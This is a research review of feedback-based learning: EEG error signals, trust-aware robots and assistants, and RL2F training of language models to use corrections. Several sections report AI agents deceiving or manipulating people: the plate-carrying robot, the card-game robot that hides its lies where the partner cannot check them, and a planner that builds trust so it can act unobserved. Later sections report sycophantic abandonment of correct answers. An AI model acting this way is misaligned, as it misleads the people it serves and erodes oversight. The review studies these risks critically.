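In an experiment that Xavier Fidêncio and colleagues also describe, Iturrate and colleagues trained an EEG decoder without labelled trials. Eight people each watched a cursor move on a grid of 25 squares with one target square in mind. For every possible target, the program worked out which moves would have been mistakes and checked whether the EEG after those moves was consistent with that. This allowed it to identify the target and train the decoder at the same time. The cursor reached 6.9 correct targets on average, compared with 4.0 after ordinary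 calibration, but it also reached 1.5 wrong ones, compared with 0.1. The method depends on a short list of possible goals.

Another way to spare people from wearing an EEG cap is to predict their brain responses. *Neuro-Cognitive Reward Modeling for Human-Centered Autonomous Vehicle Control* (2026) trains a network to predict these responses from images of the road, and uses the predictions as part of a simulated car's reward. The car can then train without live EEG, much as GUIDE continues training after its trainer leaves. The network's predictions will not reflect any later change in what people consider a mistake.

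### What the signal leaves out

An error-related potential indicates that something looked wrong to the person, but not what. If a robot arm moves too fast, tilts the can and passes too close to a bottle, the person's brain may produce one response to all three, and the robot has to learn by trial and error which to change. If half of all actions are bad, each response read by the decoder above carries about 0.19 bits of information, so it takes at least five responses to provide as much information as one error-free comparison of two clips.

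The signal also doesn't indicate what to do instead, unless there are only two options. *Correcting Robot Mistakes in Real Time Using EEG Signals* describes a robot that sorts objects and switches its choice when the observer's EEG shows an error. With more options, the person has to give more information. *Error-related potentials detection to enhance human-robot collaboration* (Achanccaray, Clodic and Roy, 2026) describes a drilling robot whose supervisor corrected it with hand gestures, which electrodes read from the arm muscles. The robot ended up at the right target 97.3% of the time, probably mostly because of the gestures, since the EEG decoder, tested on only two people, was right just 54% of the time.

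The potential may also reflect surprise more than disapproval. Ehrlich and Cheng do not determine how people respond to a correct action at an unexpected moment. If that response resembles the response to an error, a robot could be penalised for finding a better route than its observer expected.

People's responses also change during a session. Achanccaray and colleagues report that boredom and heavy mental workload both weaken the error-related potential, so a decoder calibrated on an alert person will miss more errors later. In a guessing game they review, people learned to read a robot's gaze while the robot used their error signals to adjust it. The share of correct guesses rose from 33% to between 70% and 90% within 40 trials. Replayed recordings cannot capture this mutual adaptation. All 13 studies in the review took place in laboratories.

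### Consent to an involuntary signal

Kim and colleagues count it as an advantage that these potentials arise "automatically and involuntarily", but this also means that the person cannot withhold a particular judgment. A TAMER trainer can decide not to press the key, and a user can reword a complaint before sending it to a chatbot. Someone wearing an EEG cap can keep a reaction from being recorded only by taking the cap off. People who agree to wear one therefore agree in advance to the recording of every reaction they have while wearing it, including ones they would rather have kept private.

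The recordings can also reveal more than is needed to train the robot. Since boredom and workload affect the potential, a factory that used it to train robots might also learn about its workers' attention. Recordings can also be reused after the session. Some people came to a laboratory to watch a robot turn its head, and their recordings were later used to train an arm they had never seen.

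## Agents that estimate and respond to human trust

Trust builds up over many actions, whereas an error-related potential is a reaction to a single one. Trust affects whether a person takes a robot's advice, checks its work or switches it off. An agent that can estimate trust could explain itself to a doubtful user and slow down a careless one, but it could also use the estimate to manipulate them.

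Srinivasan and Thomason (2025), in *Adjust for Trust*, define trust as a person's belief that an AI system will help them reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they have something to lose. Researchers measure it with questionnaires or by observing behaviour. A common questionnaire, by Bonnie Muir, asks how predictable and dependable a machine is and how much faith and trust the person has in it. Behavioural measures count how often people accept advice, take over from the machine or stop monitoring it. *Plan-Then-Execute* (2025) reserves the word "trust" for the attitude and calls the behaviour "reliance". People usually rely more on systems they trust, but someone in a hurry may accept advice they doubt.

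### Raising trust and calibrating it

Users can trust a system too much or too little. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025) defines trust as calibrated when a user's reliance matches the system's actual performance. Srinivasan and Thomason had doctors diagnose invented patients with advice from a simulated AI system that was right about 71% of the time. After each case, the doctors saw the correct diagnosis and rated their trust from 0 to 10. When their trust was high, they accepted 26% of the system's wrong diagnoses, compared with 8% when it was lower. When their trust was low, they rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses, compared with 40% otherwise.

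Even a doctor who knows that the system is right 71% of the time doesn't know which diagnoses are wrong. *Plan-Then-Execute* cites an earlier finding that calibrating trust is not enough by itself to improve people's decisions.

### The escape room

*Fast Adaptation with Meta-Reinforcement Learning for Trust Modelling in Human-Robot Interaction* (Gao, Sibirtseva and colleagues, 2019) tested whether people trust a robot more if it adapts to them faster. Each of the 24 participants wore a headset that added virtual walls, keys and an exit to a real room, and had to escape with help from Pepper, a humanoid robot. At three points in the maze, Pepper chose one of four remarks, such as "Do you need the second key?", and the participant answered yes or no. Pepper had to learn which remark suited the participant at each point.

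Each point was a bandit problem, in which an agent repeatedly chooses among options and sees only the reward for the one it chose. A small neural network gave each remark a probability. In the outer loop, MAML trained the network on simulated bandits, where the reward for each option came from a bell curve with its own mean and spread. The inner loop then adapted the network's weights to the participant's answers. It used trust region policy optimisation, a policy-gradient method (unrelated to human trust) that limits how much each update can change the policy.

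Half the participants interacted with this robot, and the other half with one that started without any practice and used Exp3, a standard bandit algorithm that raises the weight of options that have earned rewards. After a trial run, each participant completed four sessions of three runs, so the robot had 12 chances to adapt. After each session, participants rated how trustworthy they found the robot and how trustworthy the robot seemed to find them. The table gives the average ratings on a five-point scale.

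| Rating | Robot | Session 1 | Session 2 | Session 3 | Session 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the robot | Meta-learned | 2.92 | 3.17 | 3.75 | 3.92 |
| Trust in the robot | Exp3 | 3.03 | 2.42 | 2.83 | 2.67 |
| Feeling trusted by the robot | Meta-learned | 3.08 | 3.58 | 3.67 | 3.75 |
| Feeling trusted by the robot | Exp3 | 2.08 | 1.67 | 2.50 | 2.17 |

Across all sessions, trust in the robot averaged 3.44 with the meta-learned policy and 2.75 with Exp3, and the difference grew over time. Ratings of feeling trusted averaged 3.52 and 2.10, respectively. This second gap appeared in the first session, and the two groups' trends did not differ significantly. Gao and colleagues suggest that the meta-learned policy had already settled on at least one remark by the end of the first session.

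The robot's replies could explain much of this gap more simply. Pepper based its reply to each answer on the probability its policy gave to the remark. Below 50%, it might say "I do not believe it but fine", and above 80%, "Awesome, I knew you would say so." With four equally likely remarks, the probability starts at 25%, so a slow learner keeps telling people it doesn't believe them. Giving both robots the same replies would have shown how much the wording mattered.

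Pepper also never estimated anyone's trust. Gao and colleagues treat the pre-training as a kind of basic trust, a readiness to believe new people. The participants did not express their own preferences, because the instructions told all of them to want to escape, to ask about the walls and to need the second key. The study is reasonable evidence that people trust a robot more when it learns quickly. It is weaker evidence for meta-learning, because the two robots differed in both algorithm and pre-training. In simulation, the network learned faster with pre-training than without it, but no participant met the version without pre-training.

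### Trust as a hidden state

A planner can estimate trust by treating it as the hidden state in a partially observable decision process. *Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2018) does this for a robot that clears a table with a person. The planner needs one model of how trust changes when the robot succeeds or fails, and another of how people act at each level of trust, including how often they step in. The researchers built both models with data from an online experiment. *Trust-Aware Motion Planning for Human-Robot Collaboration under Distribution Temporal Logic Specifications* (2023) uses the same structure for a robot whose partner can take over, and represents trust on a scale from 1 to 7.

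The following example uses invented numbers. A person's trust is either high or low, and the robot starts by considering both equally likely. It then moves a plastic bottle safely. Such a success turns low trust into high trust 30% of the time, and high trust stays high 95% of the time, so the probability of high trust is now

$$0.5\times0.95+0.5\times0.30=0.625$$

Next, the robot reaches for a wine glass, and the person lets it. People with high trust do so 90% of the time and people with low trust 40% of the time. By Bayes' rule, the probability of high trust rises to

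$$\frac{0.9\times0.625}{0.9\times0.625+0.4\times0.375}\approx0.79$$

If the person had grabbed the glass instead, it would have fallen to about 0.22.

The same models let the robot plan ahead. The person would let it take the glass 65% of the time if it reached for the glass straight away, and 71% of the time if it moved the bottle first. However, the estimate depends on how accurate the model of behaviour is. A distracted person also leaves the robot alone, for example, and the planner would count this as trust.

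### Building trust and then using it

In *Trust-Aware Planning*, Zahedi, Verma and colleagues (2023) had each participant supervise a simulated robot for ten rounds. Participants filled in a short form of Muir's trust questionnaire after every round, so the researchers did not have to infer trust. The robot's map differed from the participant's, so it could take either the route the participant expected or a more efficient one that looked wrong. Participants could watch the robot and stop it, or earn extra points by labelling images instead, at the risk of a penalty if the robot failed.

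The planner divides trust into four levels. It assumes that the expected route always raises trust. It also assumes that the more efficient route lowers trust if the person is watching but raises it if they aren't, because they then learn only that the robot reached its goal. The resulting policy takes the expected route at the two lower levels and the more efficient one at the two upper levels. Participants watched less as they trusted more, from an estimated 72% of the time at the lowest level to 23% at the highest.

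The experiment compared this policy with always taking the expected route, always taking the lower-cost route, and choosing at random. In the last round, average trust on a scale from 0 to 1 was 0.74 with the trust-aware policy, 0.55 with random choice and 0.39 with the lower-cost route. Always taking the expected route built trust somewhat faster, but not significantly, and its total cost, including time spent watching, averaged 3,170, compared with 156 for the trust-aware policy. Nearly all of this difference comes from one map, on which the expected route cost 500 and the other route 19. On the other three maps, the routes differed in cost by at most 9.

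Zahedi and colleagues recruited 79 people but excluded anyone who had watched three rounds or fewer. Judging from their statistical tests, at most 60 remained. Some of those excluded probably trusted the robot from the start, so the results may not apply to such people.

This planner builds trust so that the robot can later do things its supervisor would have stopped. That is harmless if the robot's map is correct, as it was in the experiment. Zahedi and colleagues warn that a robot that may be wrong should plan for the risk of failing while unobserved, so that it does not encourage full trust it does not deserve.

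A robot can also gain trust by adopting the user's priorities. In *Effect of Adapting to Human Preferences on Trust in Human-Robot Teaming*, Bhat, Lyons and colleagues (2023) had 12 engineering students search a simulated town for threats. Before each search, an adviser recommended whether to send in an armoured robot, which protected a soldier's health but took time. The adviser estimated trust from its record of good and bad advice:

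$$\text{average trust}=\frac{\alpha_0+\text{good}}{\alpha_0+\beta_0+\text{good}+\text{bad}}$$

The starting values α₀ and β₀ describe the person's initial trust. If both are 2, trust starts at 0.5 and rises to 0.7 after five good recommendations and one bad one. A recommendation counts as good if it fits how the person weighs health against time, so an adviser with other priorities can lose trust without making a factual mistake. The adviser estimated this weighting from which recommendations the person followed.

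Each student completed three missions of 40 searches, with a different adviser each time. One adviser assumed that the student shared its priorities. Another learned the student's priorities but used them only to predict trust and behaviour. The third adopted the student's priorities. It got significantly higher trust scores on Muir's questionnaire than either of the others, and students followed its advice most often. In the ratings students gave during the missions, it had a clear advantage only over the adviser that assumed shared priorities.

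The higher agreement is unsurprising, since people readily follow advice to do what they already wanted to do. Bhat and colleagues did not test whether students would notice bad advice from an adviser that shared their priorities, so the study shows that adaptation raised trust, but not that it made that trust better calibrated.

### Robots that take advantage of trust

In *Robots that Take Advantage of Human Trust*, Losey and Sadigh (2019) use "trust" in a narrower sense. A trusting person assumes that a robot pursues its own goal without trying to influence them. The paper's example is a person and a robot setting a table over two turns. Either can carry up to two plates in a turn, but not while the other is carrying. Each plate on the table is worth one point to both. Carrying u plates in a turn subtracts 0.2u² points from the robot's score or 0.25u² from the person's.

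If the person knows how hard carrying is for the robot, the robot carries two plates each turn. It scores 4 − 0.2 × (4 + 4) = 2.4, and the person scores 4. A trusting person who doesn't know this can be misled. The robot brings only one plate, and the person concludes that carrying is hard for it and brings two. The robot now scores 3 − 0.2 = 2.8, while the person scores 3 − 0.25 × 4 = 2. The robot has gained 0.4 points, the person has lost 2, and there is one fewer plate on the table. The deception followed from maximising the robot's reward with an accurate model of a trusting person, without anyone programming the robot to deceive. A more suspicious person who expected carrying to be easy for the robot would bring no plates, and the robot would carry all four.

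Losey and Sadigh then had ten volunteers use a keyboard to keep a simulated pendulum upright with help from a virtual robot. One of the robot's goals was to get the person to do more of the work, as a rehabilitation robot might. One version of the robot always pushed the pendulum towards upright, while the other deliberately pushed it further off balance at the start. Each volunteer completed five trials with each version.

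When the robot unbalanced the pendulum, people controlled it more of the time, but it stayed upright less of the time. Both differences were statistically significant. On a seven-point scale, agreement that the robot wanted to keep the pendulum upright fell from 5.60 to 3.45. People's confidence that they understood the robot hardly changed, at 5.45 and 5.05.

Losey and Sadigh conclude that the robot misled people about its goal. But the 3.45 figure also reflects answers to a question about whether the robot's objective differed from the participant's, and it did, because it included getting the person to do more. People may have worked harder simply because the pendulum was falling. The survey had no question about trust, and the robot unbalanced the pendulum using a simple rule inspired by the trust model, not a plan computed from it. The plate example is therefore the clearer demonstration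 of exploitation, though it is only theoretical. Such influence does not always hurt the person. In a simulation of two partners pushing a table, a robot that first pulled it the wrong way lowered the simulated person's costs as well as its own.

### Whether trust belongs in the objective

Tsoi, Hsiung and colleagues (2026), in *Coadaptive Value Alignment*, argue that agents should model their influence on people explicitly. In their proposal, the agent keeps a belief about the person's trust, expectations and comfort, as well as the state of the task, and its reward has two parts:

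$$R(e,p,a)=\langle r_{\text{task}}(e,a),\;r_{\text{sat}}(e,p,a)\rangle$$

Here e is the state of the task, p is the person's hidden state and a is the agent's action. The first part rewards progress on the task and the second rewards the person's satisfaction. Designers have to decide how much weight to give satisfaction, and their choice can change which action scores higher. Suppose that working fast scores 10 for the task and 2 for satisfaction, while working slowly and explaining each step scores 8 and 6. If both parts count equally, working slowly scores higher, by 14 to 12. If satisfaction counts a quarter as much as the task, working fast scores higher, by 10.5 to 9.5.

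A small study supports the assumption that a robot's actions change how people see it. Students took turns steering Spot, a four-legged robot, and watching it. Each driver was told to steer either competently or incompetently, and the observers did not know which. The instructions correlated with ratings of competence at 0.69 for observers and 0.78 for drivers, so people could tell good steering from bad. The study did not measure trust, and the robot did not adapt to anyone.

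Tsoi and colleagues concede that an agent able to influence a person's mental state for good can use the same means for harm, which they call "influential inseparability". The risk applies to their own reward, which they suggest might favour positive surprise. A delivery robot can produce positive surprise by promising to arrive in 20 minutes when it needs only 10.

They argue for modelling influence anyway because agents influence people whether or not designers account for it. If the model includes trust, designers can limit how fast an agent may change that trust, or penalise actions that reduce a person's autonomy. These safeguards are still proposals.

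Bhat and colleagues would leave out a separate reward for gaining trust. They argue that it is unnecessary because an agent with the same priorities as its user has no reason to manipulate trust. Their argument depends on the assumption that people who distrust the agent ignore its advice and decide for themselves. If they instead do the opposite of what it recommends, the agent can steer them by giving bad advice.

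*ToP-ToM* (Yu, Serhan and Cangelosi, 2023) simulated a card game in which a robot that secretly knew whether an opponent was cheating advised its partner whether to challenge. When trained only for the team's success, the robot learned to use reverse psychology on a distrustful partner. This worked 3,484 times when the opponent was cheating and 454 times when the opponent was honest. With an added reward for trust that applied when trust was low, it worked 192 and 1,468 times, respectively.

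The added reward cut total deception by more than half but moved most of what remained to rounds where the partner could not discover it. If the robot falsely accuses an honest opponent of cheating and the partner declines to challenge, the cards stay face down and the lie stays hidden. If the robot advises against challenging a cheating opponent and the partner challenges anyway, the cards show that the advice was wrong. The robot also became less helpful, with the share of correct decisions falling from 74% to 63%.

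These results support modelling trust but not rewarding it for its own sake. Leaving trust out of the reward doesn't prevent manipulation, because a planner that can predict trust can use it to pursue any other goal, as the plate-carrying robot did. Rewarding trust mainly discourages deception that people will notice. A better objective might penalise the gap between a person's trust and the agent's reliability, so that the agent would lose reward if people trusted it too much. The agent would need good estimates of both, and for language-model assistants even trust is hard to estimate.

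### Trust in language-model assistants

Srinivasan and Thomason tested a way to correct users' trust in an assistant without trying to maximise it. The assistant was a small language model that helped people answer science questions, with 30 people in each group. It added an explanation supporting its answer when a user's trust was below 5 out of 10, and a reason why the answer might be wrong when trust was above 8. At moments of low or high trust, users' accuracy rose from 58.4% to 67.8%. Distrustful users rejected 44.4% of the correct answers they had at first disagreed with, down from 65.1%. Trusting users accepted 42.4% of the wrong ones, down from 56.4%.

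In related tests with a simulated assistant, always showing explanations helped less and sometimes did harm. Making trusting users wait ten seconds before deciding also reduced overreliance. Showing distrustful users a false message that the AI was "thinking" did not help.

The method depends on users reporting their trust after every question, which few would do in daily life. Srinivasan and Thomason also tried to predict trust from features of the interaction, such as how often the assistant had been right. The best predictions correlated with reported trust at only 0.51.

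Users in that study also saw the correct answer each time. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when users don't see it. Students discussed five reasoning questions with a language model instructed to argue for a particular answer. On the first four questions, the model was either always right or always wrong. On the fifth question in the largest experiment, it argued against a correct answer that the student had given with great confidence.

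Among students who were told the correct answer after each conversation, 67% gave in to the model that had been right before, and 21% to the one that had been wrong. Without this feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, which did not differ significantly. Trust started high and fell only when students saw evidence of mistakes, whereas Jones and colleagues had expected the assistant to earn it gradually. The model was instructed to persuade students, unlike ordinary assistants, so these rates may not apply to everyday use.

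Another of their experiments shows how much questionnaire answers and behaviour can differ. Without feedback, students gave the model that had always been wrong a higher rating for how often it was mistaken (4.0 on a seven-point scale) than the model that had always been right (3.0). But on a final question they were unsure about, 89% accepted the unreliable model's answer and 90% accepted the reliable model's. An assistant that estimated trust from acceptance alone would get almost the same estimate for users it had misled as for users it had helped.

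## Training a language model to take correction: RL2F

People can object to a language model's answer in words, and they often give a reason. A remark such as "you dropped a minus sign in the second line" gives the model far more information than a button press, a choice between clips or a brain signal, but the model still has to connect the remark to its own work. Researchers have used meta-learning to train agents in advance to make this connection.

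### Two earlier systems

In *Guiding Policies with Language via Meta-Learning* (2018), Co-Reyes, Gupta and colleagues gave a simulated agent instructions such as "Move green triangle to green square" in a building with six closed rooms. The agent did not know which rooms held the triangle and the square. After each failed attempt, a program named the first step the agent had missed, such as "enter the blue room", and the agent tried again. Its policy took in the instruction, the earlier attempts and all the corrections so far, so its behaviour could change while its weights stayed the same.

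The researchers trained those weights with a form of DAgger on 1,700 practice tasks. A program served as the expert, and the data included the agent's attempts after each correction. On new tasks, the agent completed 7% of the steps from the instruction alone, 46% after one correction and 82% after five. An agent given all five steps at the outset completed 73%. Five yes-or-no remarks, such as "you are in the wrong room", brought the agent to only 9%. A program wrote all the corrections from a fixed grammar, so we can learn little from these results about how people would phrase corrections.

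Woodward, Finn and Hausman (2019), in *Learning to Interactively Learn and Assist*, trained two agents together, without language, to collect objects on a grid. Both received the same reward, but only one, the principal, always knew which objects to collect. In one version, the principal lost points for moving, and the assistant already knew the target half the time, so showing it the target unprompted often wasted points. Without being programmed to do so, the assistant learned to ask by stepping into the principal's view when it needed to know. The principal learned to answer by moving closer to the object if it was worth collecting and staying away otherwise.

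Ten people later took the principal's place in a different game, where the assistant had to infer from their movements whether to collect lemons or plums. They scored 4.2 points per game with the assistant and 3.8 alone. The assistants reached 4.6 with the artificial partners they had trained with. In 12% of the games with people, the assistants chose the wrong fruit, and without those games the average was 4.7. The assistants had adapted to the habits of one artificial partner, and people did not always move the same way. The test with people also didn't include question-asking, which had emerged only between agents.

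### A teacher with the solution in hand

RL2F (Reinforcement Learning with Language Feedback) applies the same idea to conversation. Klissarov, Cook and colleagues developed it at Google DeepMind and described it in *Improving Interactive In-Context Learning from Natural Language Feedback* (2026). A student model attempts a math problem, and a program checks the answer. If the answer is wrong, a teacher model that can see the solution gives a hint without revealing it, and the student tries again. The student gets a reward of 1 if it solves the problem within the allowed number of turns and 0 otherwise.

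The teacher can be a copy of the student, because its advantage comes from seeing the solution. Any problem with a checkable answer can therefore become a conversation without a person writing hints. In a companion paper, *Learning to Learn from Language Feedback with Social Meta-Learning*, Cook, Antognini and colleagues (2026) found that training with a stronger teacher made little difference to the student. A stronger teacher did help when it gave the hints during the test.

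Let x be the problem, a_t the student's attempt on turn t and f_t the hint that follows it. The student draws each attempt from

$$a_t\sim\pi_\theta(\,\cdot\mid x,a_1,f_1,\dots,a_{t-1},f_{t-1})$$

During the conversation, the weights θ stay fixed and only the text after the bar grows. In this inner loop, the student learns about one problem from the hints it receives. The outer loop changes θ after the conversation, based on whether the student eventually solved the problem. Over many problems, it favours weights that make good use of hints. The name RL2F refers to RL², which has the same structure but uses a network's internal state in place of the conversation. An RL² agent sees its rewards during the task, while an RL2F student can infer them because a hint arrives only after a wrong answer.

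Cook and colleagues describe the outer loop in more detail. For each problem, the student holds eight separate conversations of up to four turns. The training algorithm, GRPO, compares each conversation's reward r_k with the rest of the group:

$$A_k=\frac{r_k-\text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

Training makes the student's messages more likely when A_k is positive and less likely when it is negative. If a problem is too hard for the student to solve alone, eight single attempts all earn 0, so A_k is 0 for each and the student learns nothing. If hints lead to success in two of eight conversations, A_k is about +1.73 for those two and about −0.58 for the other six (ignoring a discount that Cook and colleagues applied for each extra turn), so the student can learn from the problem.

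### Comparison with stored solutions

Klissarov and colleagues compared RL2F with two methods without conversation. Supervised fine-tuning trained the model on stored pairs of problems and solutions, as in passive supervised labelling. Single-turn reinforcement learning rewarded correct answers but allowed only one attempt and no hints. The first student, a fairly small model called Gemma 3 12B, trained on competition mathematics.

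On 500 new problems, all three methods gave similar results on the first attempt. The RL2F student then improved more than the others with each hint. Although it had practised only on mathematics, it also made better use of hints about programming, where the teacher saw test results instead of a solution. Cook and colleagues found that the skill also transferred from programming to mathematics.

An RL2F conversation contains up to four attempts, so the student gets more practice per problem than in single-turn training. To compensate, Cook and colleagues gave the single-turn method 32 attempts per problem instead of 8, but it still fell behind as the conversations went on. They also fine-tuned a student on recordings of successful conversations, and this worked less well than reinforcement learning on live ones. The recordings came from the student before training, whereas reinforcement learning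 uses on-policy data, so the hints always concern mistakes the current student makes. The student trained on live conversations had practised with at most four turns but kept improving over ten.

The larger student was Gemini 2.5 Flash, a 2025 model that reasons at length before answering. After RL2F on a private set of mathematics problems, it nearly matched the bigger Gemini 2.5 Pro when both received hints on HardMath2, a set of graduate-level problems. Klissarov and colleagues then tested Flash on 13 tasks outside mathematics. A teacher gave hints in the first three, while in the other ten the model acted in a game, puzzle or conversation.

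| Task | Teacher's hints | Before training | Single-turn RL | RL2F |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linguini (language puzzles) | Yes | 42.0 | 42.4 | 56.0 |
| Codeforces (programming) | Yes | 33.3 | 32.8 | 37.0 |
| ARC-AGI (visual puzzles) | Yes | 20.5 | 20.5 | 23.6 |
| Only Connect Wall (grouping words) | No | 53.0 | 44.8 | 72.0 |
| Maze navigation | No | 75.0 | 78.4 | 87.5 |
| Circuit decoding | No | 17.9 | 31.9 | 26.4 |
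| Twenty Questions | No | 91.8 | 91.6 | 95.5 |
| Eliciting user preferences | No | 29.3 | 27.4 | 32.5 |
| Wordle | No | 56.7 | 57.4 | 59.0 |
| Poker | No | 36.8 | 37.0 | 38.7 |
| Movie recommendations | No | 69.3 | 68.2 | 69.6 |
| Word chaining | No | 36.5 | 34.7 | 35.5 |
| Code editing | No | 21.3 | 12.2 | 18.7 |

With hints, the average was 38.9 for RL2F and 31.9 for both the original model and single-turn training. Two-thirds of that gain came from Linguini. Without hints, Klissarov and colleagues report averages of 51.7 for RL2F and 46.9 for the original model. The plain averages of the ten scores are 53.5 and 48.8, a nearly identical gap. Word grouping, mazes and circuits account for most of the difference, and several of the smaller gains could be due to chance. RL2F made the model worse at code editing, though single-turn training made it far worse.

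These results are good evidence that practice with hints teaches something that stored solutions and solitary practice do not. The evidence that this skill extends to tasks without a teacher is more mixed.

### Using a hint or just trying again

In their tests of untrained models, Klissarov and colleagues checked whether the teacher's hints gave away the answer. A program searched the hints for the solution, and a language model judged whether they revealed it. The two checks flagged 0.3% of cases, too few to explain the differences between models. But a hint can leave the student little to work out even if it doesn't contain the answer. In one published conversation, the teacher tells the student which term to delete from an equation.

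A student can also improve without using the hints, because a problem counts as solved once any attempt is right. Cupiał, Pobłocki and colleagues (2026), in *What Drives Interactive Improvement from Feedback?*, measured this with 13 open models that had no RL2F training. On competition mathematics, up to ten attempts without feedback raised the average success rate by 20.7 percentage points. Feedback from the same model raised it by 24.7 points, and feedback from the best available teacher by 36.9. Retrying alone therefore produced more than half of the largest gain. On three other benchmarks, the share was between 43% and 51%.

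Every model in the RL2F comparisons had the same number of attempts, so retrying alone cannot explain why the trained student did better. But the student may have learned to try something different each time, which would help even if it ignored the content of the hints. Giving it hints meant for another problem would test this. A measurement by Cook and colleagues suggests that the content does matter. They recorded the probability a student assigned to the correct answer after each hint. This probability rose during the conversation in a student trained on successful conversations, but showed no clear trend in the original model.

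Cupiał and colleagues also had every model serve as both student and teacher. The choice of student explained at least 77% of the variation in improvement, while the choice of teacher explained at most 12%. This supports training the student, as RL2F does.

### A model that repeats its answer

Klissarov and colleagues illustrate the difference with a problem about a travelling wave. If U is the height of the wave and z is the position relative to it, the equation becomes

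$$U''+(1-U^2)\,U'=\frac{1}{z^2}$$

and the task is to find how U behaves when z is large. Both the original model and the RL2F student first answered −1/z, which shrinks to zero. The correct answer was 1 + 1/√z, which settles at 1.

The teacher told the original model that it had probably gone wrong by assuming that U becomes small. After reasoning about this, the model repeated its answer exactly. The teacher then pointed out that the answer left an unwanted term, −2/z³, in the equation, and suggested adding something to cancel it. The model gave the same answer a third time, now without any reasoning.

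After being told that the solution need not shrink to zero, the RL2F student looked for solutions that settle at another constant, but picked the wrong one. After a second hint, that it had assumed too narrow a form for the solution, it examined what happens near U = 1 and found the correct answer.

The comparison is somewhat uneven because the teacher responded to each model separately. The first hint to the original model pointed toward the right answer, but the model dismissed it. The second hint was precise but could not have led the model to the right answer. The term that cancels −2/z³ is −1/z², and adding it gives −1/z − 1/z², which for large z is still the answer the teacher had rejected.

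In two other examples, the original model also kept its solution, once after explicitly acknowledging the hint. Klissarov and colleagues call this a possible lack of "in-context plasticity", the ability to change an answer in response to new information in the conversation. A few selected conversations can't show how common this behavior is.

### Learning to be one's own teacher

In another version of RL2F, the student also learns to predict the teacher's hints. The teacher can see the solution when writing them, but the student sees only the conversation, so it must learn to spot the mistake itself. After training, it can criticise its own attempt and then revise it without the teacher.

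This training greatly improved the model's ability to correct itself. The self-taught model did better than one that got hints from a teacher with the solution, which surprised Klissarov and colleagues. Their explanation is that the teacher's hints gave the student a sound standard for judging its own work. Models without such training get much less from self-criticism. In Cupiał and colleagues' tests, feedback from the same model changed the final success rate by −1.2 to +8.7 points compared with plain retrying.

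*Beyond Corrected Actions* (2026) reports a related result for agents that act over many turns. An expert model reviewed a student's own attempts, explained the mistakes and supplied better actions. Students that learned to reproduce the explanations chose better actions than students that learned only the corrected actions. Both results suggest that learners benefit more from a correction when it comes with a reason.

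### Asking for missing information

People often reveal what they want piece by piece, without pointing out any mistake. Cook and colleagues tested how models handle this with mathematics problems from Lost-in-Conversation, an existing benchmark that splits each problem into several messages. The original model solved 92.0% of the problems when it saw each one whole, but only 62.7% when they were split. RL2F-style training raised the score on split problems to 69.9%, compared with 63.7% for single-turn training, even though the model had practised only on complete problems.

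The student could also have asked for what was missing, but it was slow to learn this. Cook and colleagues therefore added an earlier training stage, in which they replaced some of the student's wrong answers with useful questions. The model wrote these questions with access to the solution. After this stage and the usual reinforcement learning, the student was more than five times as likely as the original model to ask for clarification and made far fewer premature guesses.

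### What changes with a human teacher

No people took part in RL2F's training, and its main tests used a teacher that knew the answer, whereas a user may know only that something looks wrong. How much the teacher's knowledge matters depends on the task. When Cupiał and colleagues let teachers see the answer, students' success rate after ten attempts rose from 19.5% to 46.3% on Linguini, but only from 36.2% to 40.8% on ARC-AGI. RL2F's largest gain from hints was also on Linguini, so that result may depend more than the others on a well-informed teacher.

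Each problem also had one fixed correct answer. A user who asks for a better opening paragraph may have no fixed target and may change their mind after seeing the next draft. Cook and colleagues leave such changing goals to future work.

RL2F trains the general skill of using hints into the model's weights, but what the student learns from a particular user disappears with the conversation, so the user has to explain the same mistake again if it recurs the next day. Klissarov and colleagues identify this as the main gap. *Reinforcing Human Behavior Simulation via Verbal Feedback* (2026) describes a way to make such lessons last. During training, a model answers, receives comments from a judge and answers again. It is then trained on both answers so that it learns to give the improved kind without comments. The method would need changes to learn from users' comments after training.

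### Could it encourage sycophancy?

Klissarov and colleagues ask whether training a model to accept feedback could make it sycophantic, meaning too ready to agree with the user, but they do not test this. RL2F could have this effect because its teacher speaks only after a wrong answer, so the student loses nothing by treating every objection as correct. Users, however, sometimes object to correct answers. Suppose a model is right 66% of the time, and a user objects to all its wrong answers and a tenth of its right ones. A model that always gives in would then abandon a correct answer after about one in six objections.

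Other kinds of training after the initial stage already seem to have this effect. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) tested 13 versions of open models from different stages of training. Models with only their initial training on text rarely dropped an answer because a user objected, but every version with further training did so.

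Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026) ran the closest test of the question so far in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*. They trained four small models to correct a wrong answer when shown evidence, then checked how often the models gave up a right answer under pressure without evidence. On algebra problems, one model corrected 15.0 percentage points more of its wrong answers but also gave up 11.7 points more of its right ones. Across all models and data sets, the training improved correction in 13 of 16 cases. In 7 of those 13, the model also gave in more often to baseless pressure, while in the other six it gave in less often. Training models both to correct wrong answers and to keep right ones reduced the conflict but did not remove it. Because the study used preference training with written evidence, its results show that the risk exists but not how large it would be for RL2F.

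More capable models show a similar link. In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) gave models multiple-choice questions with a suggested answer that contradicted the model's own and was right half the time. Claude Opus 5 adopted the suggestion 21% of the time when it came from a user and 27% of the time when it came from a source described as trustworthy. For Claude Sonnet 5, the figures were 78% and 98%. So the model that resisted users better was also much harder to correct. The researchers then took two small open models and disabled 1,000 weights that supported giving in to users, which made the models less responsive to reliable sources too.

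Room to reason seems to help. In *Room to Reconsider* (Lee, 2026), a user always objected with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", whether or not the answer was right. If a is the model's accuracy before the objection, c the share of wrong answers it then corrects and k the share of right answers it abandons, accuracy changes by

$$\Delta=(1-a)\,c-a\,k$$

One small model began with an accuracy of about 66%. When it had to reply briefly, it corrected 12.3% of its wrong answers and abandoned 8.4% of its right ones, so its accuracy fell by 1.3 points. When its replies could be more than ten times as long, it corrected 43.2% and abandoned 13.6%, and its accuracy rose by 5.7 points. RL2F probably raises c, the share of wrong answers a model corrects, but nobody has measured its effect on k, the share of right answers it abandons. k matters more for a more accurate model, which has more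 right answers to lose.

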